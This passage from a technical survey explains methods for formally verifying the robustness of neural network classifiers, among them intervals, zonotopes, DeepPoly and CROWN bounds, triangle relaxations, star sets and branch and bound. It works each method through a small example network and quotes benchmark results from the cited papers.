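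The two theorems do not conflict. The 2019 theorem guarantees a network for an error tolerance fixed in advance. At radius 0.99, the smallest margin of 1 − |x| is 0.01, so a network with an error below 0.01 suffices. The 2021 theorem requires one network to work at every radius up to 1. The margin shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1, so any fixed error eventually exceeds it.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. They place points 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. For nine or more such points, intervals cannot prove any one-hidden-layer network robust at all of them with radius 0.5. The step function above uses two hidden layers, so this limit does not apply to it. If it has one step for each change of label, intervals can prove it robust at any number of these points with radius 0.9.

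### Exact bounds and rounded numbers

Getting bounds with no error at all is harder still. The 2023 work on expressivity examines which functions have some ReLU network on which the bounds are exact for every box. With one input, intervals can be exact for any function made of straight pieces that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. With two inputs, no finite ReLU network computes even max(x, y) with exact bounds on every box, whether the bounds come from intervals or from the tightest methods that approximate each ReLU separately. For example, if max(x, y) is written as y + ReLU(x − y) and both inputs lie in [0, 1], intervals give [0, 2], though the true range is [0, 1]. The true range is easy to find by other means, because max(x, y) never falls when an input rises, so it is enough to evaluate the function at the box's lowest and highest corners.

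Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) report in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that approximating several ReLUs together does not solve this in general. But they show that such methods can become exact if one adds suitable ReLUs to the network or splits the input region into parts.

All these impossibility results assume real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that interval bounds can be exact when networks compute with rounded numbers. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some such network gives interval bounds that match the rounded function's lowest and highest values on every box. The network has to match only finitely many inputs and boxes. The continuity argument for the three points also no longer applies,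 because a function on a finite list of numbers can jump from negative to positive without passing through zero.

### Finding such a network

The theorems of Mirman and colleagues are too narrow to explain the lower accuracy of provably robust networks, although the paper presents them as an explanation. The three-point theorem does not rule out success at a radius too small to reach the midpoints, and a verifier for images usually works at one radius chosen in advance. The one-hidden-layer theorem does not cover deeper networks.

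Finding a suitable network seems a more likely obstacle. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that one exists but gave no method for training it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the existence theorem to most of the activation functions used in place of ReLU, but the size of its construction grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

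Wang and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions, no method can build such networks efficiently in every case. If one could quickly convert any network into a version on which intervals are nearly exact, a single interval calculation on the new version would give the approximate range of the original's outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, they proved that finding this range with an error below 0.5 is harder than any NP-complete problem, unless a widely held conjecture is false. Since the interval calculation is fast, the difficulty would lie in the conversion.

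## How do other shapes keep track of values that depend on each other?

Instead of looking for a network that suits intervals, a verifier can take the network as it is and use a shape that records which values depend on each other. A zonotope does this by writing every value in the network as a formula in shared unknowns. Researchers call these unknowns error terms, and each one can be anything from −1 to 1. For the example network, the region of radius ε becomes

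x1 = 1 + ε·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + ε·e2

In general, a zonotope is the set of all points

c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + … + gm·em

where c is the centre and each g lists how much one error term moves each value. In a box, every value has its own error term. In other zonotopes, two values can contain the same error term and so move together.

To find the range of a single value, the verifier starts from the centre and goes up and down by the sum of the sizes of its coefficients. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an example with two scores, 3·e1 + 2·e2 − 2 and e1 + 2·e2. The first lies in [−7, 3] and the second in [−3, 3]. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which score is higher. But subtracting the first formula from the second gives 2 − 2·e1, which is never negative, so the first score never exceeds the second.

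Linear layers act on zonotopes exactly. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the zonotope into

(Wc + b) + (W·g1)·e1 + … + (W·gm)·em

This equation is exact, so the new zonotope contains exactly the points that the layer can produce. Effects of opposite sign cancel as they do in the network, so x − x comes out as exactly 0. Twenty layers that add and subtract two inputs made the intervals 1,024 times too wide, but the same layers add no excess width to a zonotope.

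The slanted shape in Gehr and colleagues' four-point example was a zonotope. The smallest box around the four points contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope contains seven, and a general convex polygon can contain as few as five. However, the polygon's higher-dimensional version, the polyhedron, can need far more storage.

### The rule for an unstable ReLU

If a ReLU's input is never negative, the verifier uses the input's formula for the output. If the input is never positive, it replaces the formula with 0. Both steps are exact. A ReLU is unstable if its input range [l, u] includes both negative and positive numbers. No linear formula can match an unstable ReLU exactly over that range, because its graph bends at 0.

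The verifier therefore approximates the output by λ·x, for some slope λ between 0 and 1, and bounds what is left over. The leftover, ReLU(x) − λ·x, equals −λ·l at the lower end of the range. It falls to 0 at x = 0, then rises to (1 − λ)·u at the upper end. A steeper slope makes the leftover larger at the lower end and smaller at the upper end, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

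λ = u / (u − l)

The leftover then runs from 0 to u(1 − λ). The verifier writes it as its midpoint plus or minus half its width, both of which equal

η = u(1 − λ) / 2

The new formula is

y = λ·x + η + η·e_new

where e_new is a fresh error term. For every x in the range, some value of e_new gives the true output, so the rule is sound.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues published this rule in 2018 in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, for their verifier DeepZ. On a graph of output against input, the rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, and they showed that no other rule of this kind encloses a smaller area. Minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would be better, but they judged that it would take too much computation. They also derived a rule for smooth S-shaped activation functions, in which the lines take the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends of the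 input range.

Gehr and colleagues had used a more general method in AI2. It cut the zonotope where the ReLU's input is zero, handled the two parts separately, and enclosed the results in one new zonotope. This last step was slow, and the new zonotope often included a lot of space outside the two results.

### Zonotopes on the example network

At ε = 0.3, h1 stays positive and h2 lies in [−0.1, 1.1]. The slope λ is 1.1/1.2, or about 0.917, and η is about 0.046. The two scores are

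y1 = 1.5 + 0.3·e1 + 0.3·e2

y2 = 0.504 + 0.275·e1 − 0.275·e2 + 0.046·e3

and subtracting them gives

margin = 0.996 + 0.025·e1 + 0.575·e2 − 0.046·e3

The lowest value of this formula is 0.996 − 0.025 − 0.575 − 0.046 = 0.35, so the region is robust. Intervals gave a lower bound of −0.2, which was too low to prove this. The difference comes from x1. Because x1 raises both scores, its effects on the margin almost cancel in the formula, leaving a coefficient of 0.025, whereas intervals add the two effects and get 0.6.

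At ε = 0.45, h2 lies in [−0.4, 1.4], so λ is about 0.778 and η is about 0.156. The lower bound on the margin is then −0.10. The true minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust, but the method fails to prove it. For radii from 0.25 to 0.5, the lower bound is 1.25 − 3ε. Zonotopes therefore prove robustness for radii up to about 0.417, compared with 0.25 for intervals and a true limit of 0.5.

Unlike the box, the zonotope can include negative values for the output of a ReLU, which is never negative. At ε = 0.3, its formula for y2 ranges from −0.09 to 1.1. PyRAT avoids this by running intervals alongside zonotopes and keeping the tighter range for each value.

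### The first experiments

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 networks, the largest of which had about 53,000 units. In their main tests, only pixels within δ of full white could change, and they could only get brighter. With δ = 0.085, the largest value they tried, 84 pixels of one handwritten 8 could change. The tests were therefore easier than verifying a region in which all 784 pixels can get brighter or darker. AI2 proved robustness in substantially more of these tests with zonotopes than with boxes. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 units, AI2 took a few minutes, while Reluplex, an exact solver, took hours.

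A zonotope can also represent a line segment, because one error term can move every pixel at once. AI2 used such a segment to prove that the gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues could not fool a specially trained network on one image of a 0, at any strength up to 0.3. This guarantee is much weaker than local robustness at radius 0.3, because the attack changes the image in only one direction.

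DeepZ handled ordinary perturbation regions. Singh and colleagues used the first 100 test images from each dataset and limited each run to ten minutes.

| Network | Hidden units | Radius | Regions proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 seconds |
| The same | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 seconds |
| The same | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 seconds |
| MNIST, with connections that skip layers | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 seconds |
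| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 seconds |

The developers trained all of these networks with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify by using abstract shapes during training, so the percentages don't apply to ordinarily trained networks of the same size. The times rise with the radius because a larger region makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds an error term.

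### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

A zonotope has to enclose each ReLU between parallel lines. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) dropped this requirement in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced a verifier called DeepPoly. DeepPoly gives every unit one lower and one upper linear bound in terms of earlier values, and the two can have different slopes. The verifier CROWN works in much the same way, and researchers call the general method linear bound propagation.

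For an unstable ReLU with range [l, u], the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is λ·(x − l) with the same λ as before. The lower bound is α·x, and any α from 0 to 1 is sound. To bound the margin, the verifier works backwards from the scores:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU's output with one of its linear bounds. Since the aim is a lower bound on the margin, use the lower bound where the weight is positive and the upper bound where it is negative.
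3. Replace each ReLU's input with the weighted sum that produces it, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the pixels remain. The lowest value is then the formula's value at the original image, minus ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights.

The last step is the same calculation that verifies a network without ReLUs, because the verifier has by then replaced the network with a single linear function that never exceeds the true margin.

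At ε = 0.3, y1 equals x1 + x2, and the upper bound on y2 is 0.917·(x1 − x2 + 0.1). Subtracting gives

margin ≥ 0.083·x1 + 1.917·x2 − 0.092

Both weights are positive, so the lowest value is at (0.7, 0.2), where it is 0.35. The zonotope gave the same bound.

Going all the way back to the input matters. In an example by Singh and colleagues, both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and part of the network computes

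ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Each ReLU's input lies in [−2, 2], so each output is at most 2, and intervals bound the sum of the outputs by 4, though its true maximum is 2. The linear upper bounds on the outputs are 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1. Adding them cancels x2 and leaves x1 + 2, which is at most 3.

The method needs a range for every ReLU before it can choose the lines, so it repeats the backward pass for each hidden layer in turn. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, write each backward step as two matrix multiplications, one by the layer's weights and one by the slopes. This arithmetic is regular enough to run on secretly shared data, so the owner of a network and the owner of an image obtained the bound without revealing the weights or the image to each other. The computation took 0.1 to 200 seconds,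 depending on the network and the connection.

Singh and colleagues reported that DeepPoly was more precise than AI2 and DeepZ and still handled large convolutional networks. In their tests, DeepZ lost a lot of precision on larger perturbations. They also used DeepPoly to verify robustness to rotation.

### Choosing the slopes

DeepPoly sets α to either 0 or 1, whichever makes the enclosed area smaller. This means 1 when u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. A smaller area does not always give a better final bound, however. Suppose x lies in [−1, 2] and the margin is

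ReLU(x) − 0.5·x + 0.1

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. The choice of α affects the bound as follows:

| Lower bound on the ReLU | Area enclosed with the upper line | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| x (DeepPoly's choice) | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.667·x (the zonotope's slope) | 2 as a zonotope | −0.067 |
| 0.5·x | Between 1.5 and 3 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.5, the two terms in x cancel and the bound is exact. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the ReLU's output, which the area does not measure.

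A verifier can therefore treat each slope α as an adjustable number and use gradients to search for values that raise the lower bound. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the slopes change. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any time. The α in the name of the competition winner α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes.

In the example network, adjusting α changes nothing. The only unstable ReLU lowers the margin, so step 2 uses the ReLU's upper bound, which has no adjustable slope.

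### The triangle

For a single ReLU, the tightest convex shape is a triangle. (A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) On a graph of output y against input x, its corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ λ·(x − l)

For the range [−1, 2], the triangle has an area of 1, compared with 1.5 for DeepPoly's shape and 2 for the zonotope's. DeepPoly leaves out one of the two lower edges because, if it kept both, each unstable ReLU could turn one formula into two during the backward pass, and the number of formulas would multiply.

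To use all three edges, a verifier can combine the inequalities for every ReLU with the equations for the linear layers and the limits on the pixels. A single linear program then finds the smallest margin these constraints allow. But the triangles need accurate input ranges, and finding the tightest ones takes two more linear programs for every unit, one for each end of its range. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, solved all of these programs for a set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

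As a compromise, PyRAT adds the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x to a zonotope, which reduces the space between the parallel lines to the triangle. It gives each inequality an adjustable multiplier and uses gradients to improve the bound, instead of calling a linear programming solver. As with the slopes, any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so the search can stop early.

### What the shapes cost

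For a digit image with 784 pixels and a hidden layer of 1,000 units, intervals store 2,000 numbers for the layer. A zonotope starts with 784 error terms, so it stores a centre and 784 coefficients for each unit, or 785,000 numbers. Each unstable ReLU adds an error term. If each of the first five layers has 300 of them, the zonotope has 2,284 error terms after the fifth and stores almost 2.3 million numbers for a layer of the same size. PyRAT can merge error terms to stay below a set limit, which keeps the result sound but makes the shape larger.

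| Method | What it stores | Main work | Margin bound at ε = 0.3 | Margin bound at ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers per unit | About two runs of the network | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Zonotopes | One coefficient per unit for each error term | About one run per error term | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | Two linear bounds and a range per unit | One backward pass per layer | 0.35 | −0.1 |
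| Triangles | Three inequalities per unstable ReLU | Two linear programs per unit | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| True minimum | | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

General polyhedra would avoid much of the loss of precision, because they can have any number of faces and can relate any values to each other. But the number of inequalities needed to describe them can grow exponentially, which rules them out for networks with thousands of units.

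### The convex relaxation barrier

In the example network, the triangle does no better than the zonotope. The smallest margin occurs where y2 is as large as the shape allows, so only the upper edge matters, and all three methods have the same upper edge. At ε = 0.45, the input (0.55, 0.05) gives h2 = 0.5, and the true score of class 2 is also 0.5, but the upper edge allows 0.7. Class 1 scores 0.6 there, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.1.

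Salman and colleagues showed that this limit is general. DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and several other verifiers enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape, given a range for its input. The triangle is the smallest such shape, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangles and the tightest ranges. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that solve a dual problem, searching for the best multipliers rather than the worst input. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

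They ran a long computation to measure how much the barrier matters in practice. The table below gives results, as percentages of the test images, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST in three ways. The known failures include images that the network gets wrong even when they are unchanged. The fast method is a backward one from the same family as CROWN. The exact solver had an hour for each problem.

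| Training | Radius | Known failures | Not proved by the exact solver | Not proved with triangles | Not proved by the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To improve the fast method's bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the ordinary network, the exact solver could prove the regions around at least 12.9% of the images robust, but triangles could not. For the network trained on attacked images, the figure is about 27%. The extra computation helped, but most of the gap remained. The gap is small in the third row, so the barrier is much less of a problem for a network trained with verification in mind.

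Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could prove, using ten images from each collection. For MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, an attack first succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the proved radius. The true limit lies between the two radii, so these ratios overstate how far the proofs fall short by an unknown amount.

### Using more inputs, or more ReLUs, at once

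The triangle relates a ReLU's output only to the sum that enters it. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020) instead relate the output to all the values that make up the sum. They describe the tightest convex shape for this relation when those values lie in a box. Using this shape, they verified significantly more regions than similar methods did, with a modest increase in computation.

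This is enough to solve the example network. At ε = 0.45, the new shape includes the inequality

y2 ≤ x1 − 0.556·x2 − 0.022

The bound holds at all four corners of the region, and because a ReLU of a weighted sum is convex, it holds everywhere in the region. Subtracting this bound from y1 = x1 + x2 leaves 1.556·x2 + 0.022, which is at least 0.1, the true minimum. The same construction gives the exact minimum for every radius up to 0.5, so this relaxation alone verifies robustness up to the network's true limit.

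Verifiers can also enclose several ReLUs in one shape. In DeepPoly's example, the two ReLU inputs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Each can reach 2, but when one does, the other is 0. A separate triangle for each ReLU allows both outputs, y1 and y2, to be 1.5 at once, which gives the bound of 3 on their sum. A joint shape can include the inequality y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which is the exact bound.

Joint shapes that group only unstable ReLUs do not help when there is just one. Mao and colleagues, in their 2024 work on multi-neuron relaxations, illustrate this with max(x1, x2), written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). With both inputs in [0, 1], the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. k-ReLU, the first method to relax several ReLUs together, gives the same bound because it groups only unstable units. The bound drops to the exact value, 1, once the shape also includes the stable unit that carries x2. The example network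 has the same problem because h2 is its only unstable unit and the missing information is in h1.

### A barrier for every convex shape

Even the tightest joint shapes have a limit. Mao and colleagues describe a network with two inputs in [−1, 1] whose first layer produces two values, u1 and u2. The pairs that can occur fill a triangle where u1 + u2 is at most 1, plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

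|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

The smallest value over the pairs that can occur is 1. But any convex shape that contains both (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. A verifier that encloses each layer in a convex shape therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, however many ReLUs it considers together. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large enough number makes the error arbitrarily large.

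A verifier could instead relax several layers together. That solves this example, but adding layers that pass their inputs on unchanged can make the network too deep for any joint shape to span. Mao and colleagues prove that the limit remains even if each shape may span 99% of the layers. Only a shape that covers every layer is always exact, and finding it amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

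Adding suitable ReLUs to the network can still make joint shapes exact, but the proof uses ReLUs that clip the output to its exact range, so that range must already be known. Joint shapes can also greatly reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check when it splits a problem into parts.

### Which ReLUs to combine

The number of joint inequalities grows quickly with the size of the group. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) consider inequalities that add, subtract or leave out each ReLU in a group. There are 4 combinations for two ReLUs, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore pick two or three units from a single layer, those whose separate bounds seem to lose the most precision, and use ordinary linear bounds everywhere else.

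Shmuel and Katz built this into Marabou, a verifier that splits undecided problems into cases, and used it only for the first round of bounds. They tested it on 344 local robustness problems on small MNIST networks, with a limit of just under four hours each. Marabou solved 202 with its usual DeepPoly bounds and 301 with joint bounds for the selected units. When they applied joint bounds to nearly all unstable units, it solved only 94, because computing the bounds used up most of the time. That last version was their own, so the result is weak evidence of how well other tools that combine many units would do.

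Most of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 units, where the number of solved problems rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. Its units were leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. On a network that also multiplies values together, combining nearly all the units solved all 36 problems, compared with 29 for the selective version and 10 for DeepPoly, but took almost two hours per problem on average.

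*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) tightens the bounds by using the sign of each ReLU's effect on the margin. If a ReLU in the last hidden layer raises the margin, the triangle loses no precision, because minimising the margin pushes the ReLU's output down to the triangle's lower edges, which match the ReLU exactly. Only the ReLUs that lower the margin need exact treatment, which removes about half of the on-or-off choices in that layer. The method then treats each earlier layer as if it were the last, to get tighter ranges for the layers after it. A version that may leave regions undecided proved more regions robust than PRIMA, an established method that relaxes several ReLUs together, and took 44.6% less time.

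## How can a verifier reach a definite yes or no?

If a bound fails to prove a region robust and an attack finds no counterexample, the answer is still unknown. This happens with the example network at ε = 0.45, where zonotopes, DeepPoly and triangles all give a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, even though no counterexample exists.

The trouble comes from the one unstable ReLU, whose input is h2. A verifier can treat the two signs of h2 separately, as the hand calculation of the network's true limit did:

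- If h2 is at least 0, the margin is 2·x2. Since x2 is at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.1.
- If h2 is at most 0, the margin is h1, which is at least 0.6.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the region is robust. Neither case needs an over-approximation of the ReLU, because the network is linear within each.

At ε = 0.55, the lowest margin in the first case is −0.1. The input (1, −0.05) has this margin, with scores of 0.95 and 1.05, so the same split that proved robustness at the smaller radius now gives a counterexample.

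Real networks have thousands of ReLUs, so whether a verifier can finish in practice depends largely on how many cases it has to consider. Exact propagation splits the set at every unstable ReLU, while branch and bound splits only when the bounds are too loose to decide whether the network is robust.

### Star sets

Cutting a zonotope in two usually leaves pieces that are not zonotopes, because a zonotope has to be symmetric about its centre. A star set has no such restriction. It consists of all points

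c + a1·v1 + a2·v2 + … + am·vm

where c is the centre, the v's are basis vectors, and the coefficients a1 to am satisfy a list of linear constraints. If the only constraints are that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the star set is a zonotope. With other constraints it can be any bounded convex polyhedron.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, used star sets to compute a network's outputs exactly. A linear layer changes the centre and the basis vectors but leaves the constraints alone. A cut adds one constraint and leaves the centre and basis vectors alone. Both operations are exact and need little computation. For each ReLU, the method then works as follows:

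1. Use linear programming to find the lowest and highest input to the ReLU.
2. If the input is never negative, change nothing. If it is never positive, set that coordinate to zero.
3. Otherwise, cut the star where the input is zero. In the negative piece, set the coordinate to zero.

At ε = 0.45, the star that reaches the example network's ReLUs is

h1 = 1.5 + 0.45·a1 + 0.45·a2

h2 = 0.5 + 0.45·a1 − 0.45·a2

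with both coefficients between −1 and 1. The cut adds the constraint a2 − a1 ≤ 1.11 to one piece and a2 − a1 ≥ 1.11 to the other. The first piece is a pentagon. The second collapses to a line segment from (1.1, 0) to (1.9, 0) when its second coordinate becomes zero. Together they contain exactly the scores that the network can produce. The smallest margin is 0.1 on the pentagon and 1.1 on the segment.

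The coefficients also describe the input, since x1 = 1 + 0.45·a1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.45·a2. So if part of an output piece falls in the wrong class, the constraints on that part identify every input that leads there. At ε = 0.55, these are the inputs with x2 between −0.05 and 0. Star sets give this whole strip, whereas an attack would return one point from it.

### How many pieces there are

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of pieces, so k of them can produce up to 2^k. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis* notes that the actual number is usually much smaller. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, which would allow about 10^90 pieces. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) counted 338,600 pieces for one of the networks' safety properties.

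NNV, Tran and colleagues' tool, took 12,576 seconds to process those pieces. The exact mode of nnenum, a newer tool, took 88 seconds on the same laptop. Much of the speedup came from solving fewer linear programs. nnenum keeps a zonotope alongside each star, and if the zonotope shows that a ReLU's input has only one sign, it skips the linear program.

The order of the search also affected how many problems were solved. Bak and colleagues tested 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Taking every piece through one layer before starting the next layer solved about 90 of them. Following one piece to the end before returning to the others solved about 120, mainly because it reached counterexamples sooner. With all the improvements and 12 parallel threads, nnenum solved all 180.

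Exact propagation can still do a lot of unnecessary work. One ACAS Xu property fails only if a certain output exceeds 1,500, and on one of the networks that output never reaches 1. A very crude bound would prove the property, but exact propagation goes through every piece anyway. On another property, which covers the whole input space, nnenum explored hundreds of millions of pieces over about 100 minutes before it found a violation.

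It therefore makes sense to try an over-approximation first. A verifier can add one new coefficient for the ReLU's output and constrain it with the three sides of the triangle, instead of cutting the star. This method keeps a single star throughout the network, but it proved only 68 of the 180 problems.

NNV and nnenum combine the two approaches. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose over-approximation, a tighter one and finally exact propagation. It may skip the earlier steps depending on the problem. nnenum also starts with fast over-approximations and, when they fail, splits ReLUs. *nnenum* (2021) reports that the obvious way of adding such refinement made verification slower, because the over-approximation errors cascaded.

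### Branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers use branch and bound, which does not compute the set of outputs at all. It only tries to determine whether the margin can reach zero:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the region is robust.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, for instance by running the network on the input where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is negative, stop.
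3. Choose an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems. In one, the ReLU is on, so its input is at least 0 and passes through unchanged. In the other it is off, so its input is at most 0 and its output is 0.
4. Compute a bound for each subproblem and discard those with a positive bound.
5. Go back to step 2 with one of the remaining subproblems. If there are none, the region is robust.

The subproblems form a tree. For the example network at ε = 0.45, the bound at its root is −0.1. The two subproblems have bounds of 0.1 and 0.6, both positive, so the search ends after one split.

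The procedure ends because each split fixes one ReLU for the rest of that branch. With N ReLUs, each path down the tree has at most N splits, so there are at most 2^N final cases. In a final case, the margin is a linear function and the splits are linear constraints, so a linear program finds the exact minimum. Either this minimum is positive and the verifier discards the case, or the input that attains it is a counterexample to robustness.

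### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input region itself. For example, it can use plain intervals on the example network at ε = 0.45 and cut the range of x1 into equal slices. A slice of width w gives a lower bound of 0.1 − w on the margin. Nine slices, each 0.1 wide, fail because their bound is zero, but ten succeed. Cutting the range of x2 alone never works, because the slice nearest x2 = 0.05 has a bound close to −0.8 however thin it is.

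The number of slices needed grows quickly near the true limit, from 50 at ε = 0.49 to 500 at ε = 0.499. At ε = 0.5 the smallest margin is exactly zero, and no number of slices would give a definite answer. Splitting the ReLU takes two cases at each of these radii and finds the tie at 0.5.

Better bounds reduce the number of slices. With zonotopes at ε = 0.45, halving the range of x1 gives a bound of 0.1 for the upper half and −0.03 for the lower half. Halving the lower half gives bounds of 0.02 and 0.065, so three slices are enough.

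Input splitting can work well for networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. For a digit image, halving the range of every pixel once would give 2^784 pieces. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits ReLUs for this reason. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, while CORA splits both at the same time.

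### Carrying a split into the bounds

Splitting a ReLU puts a new constraint on the inputs. If h2 is at most 0, for example, then x1 cannot exceed x2. A linear program can include this constraint. The backward pass of CROWN is much faster, but it minimises a linear function over all the pixel ranges and cannot include it. This is why the second case at ε = 0.45 got a bound of 0.6, although its true minimum is 1.1. The input that gives 0.6 is (0.55, 0.05), where h2 is positive, so it does not belong to that case.

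Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with multipliers. In the second case the margin is x1 + x2, and x1 − x2 is never positive. For any β of at least 0, it follows that

margin ≥ x1 + x2 + β·(x1 − x2)

The right-hand side is again a linear function, and the verifier can minimise it over the whole square as before:

| β | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
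| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 |

With β = 1 the bound is exact. Every other nonnegative β also gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for good values as it does for the slopes α. In a deeper network, each split ReLU has its own multiplier. The verifier adds the extra term when the backward pass reaches that ReLU's layer, then carries it back to the pixels with the other terms.

A verifier can also use the multipliers to detect splits that no input satisfies. At ε = 0.2, h2 is always positive. If a verifier assumed that h2 was at most 0, its bound for β above 1 would be 1.5 + 0.1·β. This bound grows without limit as β increases, which shows that the subproblem is empty. CROWN alone cannot detect this, so combining it with branch and bound does not give a complete verifier. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is both sound and complete.

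They tested it on 100 problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. The figures are averages per problem:

| Bounding method | Rule for choosing splits | Branches | Time | Unsolved after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 seconds | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 seconds | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 208,018 | 118 seconds | 3% |

The linear programs took more than two seconds per branch, while β-CROWN processed around 2,000 branches a second. The linear programming time comes from earlier work on different hardware, so the ratio is only rough. Many fast calculations suited to a graphics processor turned out to be far more useful than a few careful ones.

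The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of splits on each path. If every path needed 30 splits, there would be about a billion final cases, which would take around six days to check at 2,000 a second. With 40 splits, it would take more than 17 years. Branch and bound works when most paths end early, but is too slow when each split raises the bound only slightly.

A verifier that stops splitting early still has a valid bound, because the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems holds for the whole region. Wang and colleagues applied splitting to 1,000 MNIST images with a small convolutional network. CROWN alone proved 15.8% of them robust, and PRIMA, which relaxes several ReLUs together, proved 59.8%. β-CROWN with splitting proved 72.7%, and attacks had already ruled out any result above 73.2%. Splitting avoids the convex relaxation barrier, which limits what a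 verifier can prove with one shape for the whole region, because it gives each subproblem its own shape.

### Which ReLU to split

The last two rows of the table above differ only in the rule for choosing the next ReLU, and the better rule more than halved the number of branches. A toy network in *Learning to Split* (2025) shows why. Splitting one of its ReLUs closes a branch immediately, whereas splitting another only establishes that x1 is at most x2 in one branch and at least x2 in the other, so the verifier has to continue in both.

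BaBSR scores each unstable ReLU by quickly estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. FSB (filtered smart branching) shortlists ReLUs by these scores, then tries each split on the list and computes the resulting bounds. α,β-CROWN uses a version of FSB with a small shortlist by default, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). *Learning to Split* trains its rule for choosing splits by reinforcement learning.

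Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one. They do this only near the top of the tree, because a bad choice there repeats the same work in every branch below it. In Marabou, their rule counts how many further ReLUs become stable in each of the two cases. If the counts are a and b, the score is

a·b / (a + b + 1)

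Nine in one case and one in the other score 0.8, while five in each score 2.3. The formula therefore gives higher scores to splits that make progress in both cases, which is sensible because the verifier has to finish both. Lookahead deeper than one split combines the scores of the lower splits in the same way.

The trial splits can also show that a ReLU never needs to be split. If its input is nonnegative whether another ReLU is on or off, then it is nonnegative everywhere. Davis and colleagues used this deduction in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter input ranges can change the choice of slopes and make later bounds looser. Across the two tools, lookahead solved up to 57% more problems, but trying so many splits would not be worthwhile on problems that a verifier can solve quickly anyway.

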